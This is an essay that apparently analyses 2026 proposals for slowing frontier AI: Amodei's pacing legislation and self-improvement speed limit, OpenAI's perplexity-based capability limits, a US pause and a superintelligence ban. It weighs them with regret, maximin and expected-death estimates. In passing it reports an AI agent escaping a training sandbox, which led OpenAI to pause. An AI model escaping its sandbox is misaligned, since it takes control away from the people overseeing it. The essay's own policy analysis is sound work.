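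One difficulty with waiting for more instructive models before slowing down is that a company could always use the same argument to wait longer, because next year's models will be even more instructive. In Gan's simulations, waiting for stronger models did little better than pausing at once, even when those models made safety research more productive.

The lack of anything useful to study in 2023 also doesn't explain Amodei's more recent change of mind. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), he still considered a slowdown essentially impossible in January 2026 because autocracies would carry on regardless. That obstacle remained in September. The first two steps don't require autocracies to cooperate, but they can provide only as much time as the democracies' lead allows.

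A different objection is that Amodei has too much at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry can police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf replies in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the banks. An evaluator at Anthropic can report a broken promise but can't impose a fine.

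Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes some way towards meeting this objection by proposing legislation with five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the dangers whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations they license, test the models.
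3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company has to accept them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing.** The government can hold back models that reach certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match.

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model's internal use as well as its release. This would fill the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed in rules that apply only at release. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports him on both points but criticises his underlying view that competent, moderately cautious developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei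 asserts this more than he argues for it.

The speed limit is the easiest principle to quantify. Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates its effect with a model built by the AI Futures Project. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both are median estimates with wide uncertainty.

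In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period. Lifland predicts that keeping to it throughout this stage of AI development would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. By comparison, modeling suggests that the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues while the training waits. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a company can give up a large part of its lead without making the world much safer.

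If AI proves safe, the longer waiting period will have postponed its benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for three diseases imply that AI might eventually prevent about 1.15 million deaths a year. If a five-month delay in advanced AI set medical progress back by the same amount, roughly 480,000 more people would die. Even if only deaths among people alive today matter, the rule would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points. If, much more optimistically, AI would end death entirely, the delay would lead to about 26 million deaths, and the rule would have to reduce the risk by about 0.3 points. Someone who thinks, like Castro, that estimates of extinction risk have no empirical basis won't accept either comparison. But for anyone who takes a risk of several per cent seriously, a few months' delay looks like a small loss if researchers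 use the time well.

Some of Amodei's reasoning can be interpreted as similar to minimax regret, although he never mentions regret. He describes Anthropic as looking for "a middle way" between depriving humanity of AI's benefits and recklessly building it too fast. Minimax regret favoured pacing in the earlier example, where those two errors were about equally bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee supports the general approach, but it doesn't show that 60 or 90 days is the right wait.

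### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

By the autumn, OpenAI's leaders also wanted a slower pace. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and expected companies to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

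*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal that would require a company to show it has adequate safeguards before its AI passes each threshold. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say they don't want a permanent stop because continuing to build smarter AI is imperative. But they also warn that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If that is right, even perfect alignment would not by itself justify removing the limits OpenAI calls for.

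To measure progress towards a threshold, OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. For each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word), the model gives a probability p to the one that actually comes next. The score is

perplexity = e^loss, where loss = the average of −ln(p)

If the model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit would therefore be a perplexity that a company promised not to go below.

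Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's figures, but argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model learns, for example, to write code and solve scientific problems. Perplexity is measured before this stage, so a company could stay within the limit and still make the finished system much more powerful.

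The proposal also lacks a first limit, an inspector and a penalty, as Constantin points out. An older paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, let a shared auditor test all their models, or follow a legal requirement to pause. Pachocki's version avoids some of the antitrust problem because each company would adopt the common limits individually, but then nobody could make a company keep its promise.

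OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". A company that pauses alone may fall behind, which is a reason to adopt shared rules and to doubt voluntary ones.

Altman and Brockman come close to worst-case reasoning when they write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. The comparison to maximin is an interpretation, since they don't use the term. Taken literally, their statement would justify giving up every benefit of superintelligence to avoid even a slight chance of losing control. The practical effect depends largely on how strong a company's proof must be before it may pass a threshold. If reasonable evidence is enough, a false alarm might delay development by a few months. If OpenAI means certainty,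 the first limit could become permanent, because nobody can be certain how a more capable system will behave.

### Pausing AI research and development

The AI Futures Project supports much of Amodei's proposed legislation but thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland says this would gain time and show China that the US was serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international agreement to slow down. If they failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China.

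Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei hopes that one or two extra years would make a large difference, and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The US is not that many years ahead of China, so if it slowed down alone it would use up its lead before the risk was that low, and an international agreement is probably necessary. Export controls on chips could lengthen the lead, but probably not indefinitely.

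A unilateral US pause might leave some time for negotiation. If China needed a year to catch up, as the rival does in Gan's model, negotiators would have to agree on terms and monitoring within that year for the US to keep any of its lead. If they took longer, the US could also lose its bargaining power.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what officials should measure. Under Amodei's fifth principle, officials would judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its capabilities. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research and development. He expects decisions about blocking individual models to be contested while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. A cap is probably easier to check, although companies could try to disguise capability research as something else. But a cap can increase the danger if safety research makes no progress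 in the meantime, as Gan's simulations showed.

The AI Futures Project aims to prevent existentially dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely". This aim resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle, limited to catastrophes, though Lifland doesn't invoke the principle. The exception for China makes the position more flexible. Maximin favours stopping only if stopping avoids the worst outcome. If a rival continues anyway, people could still lose control of AI, and the country that stopped would have no say in how its rival built it. In that case, resuming slowly can be the more cautious choice.

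A false alarm would do much more harm with a pause than with pacing. A ten-year pause that delayed medical progress by the same amount would lead to about 11.5 million deaths on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, and roughly 620 million if AI would have ended death. To save as many lives as it loses in expectation, counting only people alive today, the pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.14 percentage points in the first case and between 7 and 8 in the second. A supporter who thinks the chance of extinction is 50% and that research during the pause would halve it expects a reduction of 25 points, well above both thresholds. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could justify the pause only in the first case, because it can't reduce the risk by more than 2 points.

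### Banning superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Like the strong form of the precautionary principle, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build it, but it requires less than the certainty Blackwelder demands. The ban could still last a very long time, because it would continue as long as a substantial minority of scientists had doubts.

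A ban on superintelligence needs a test that officials can apply before anyone has built it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, published a draft international agreement based on computing power. It would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for the EU's systemic-risk duties. States would also have to monitor any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips, or the equivalent. A group that size costs around half a million dollars, so inspectors would have to monitor many universities and smaller companies as well as the largest AI companies.

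The draft would let people keep using current AI systems, and some other supporters of a ban would forbid only AI that is general, autonomous and smarter than people. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends largely on whether the main medical gains require superintelligence. A strict limit on training would also hold back many useful systems that would never have been superintelligent.

The case for a ban makes most sense as worst-case reasoning, although its supporters don't necessarily put it that way. It can also rest on option value, since a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible. But the option is valuable only if the ban can end and safety research continues while it lasts. Researchers would have to make progress without building the systems they most need to understand, and Amodei said in 2023 that this may be hard with models that are too weak.

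In April 2026 Winter and Bullock thought an international treaty against frontier AI development had no realistic chance in the near future. Lotz reports that the politics have since shifted, with control of Congress about to change and calls for new restrictions growing. Congress could pass a national ban without waiting for other countries, but the ban would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A treaty would normally need approval from two-thirds of the US Senate, and would do little without China.
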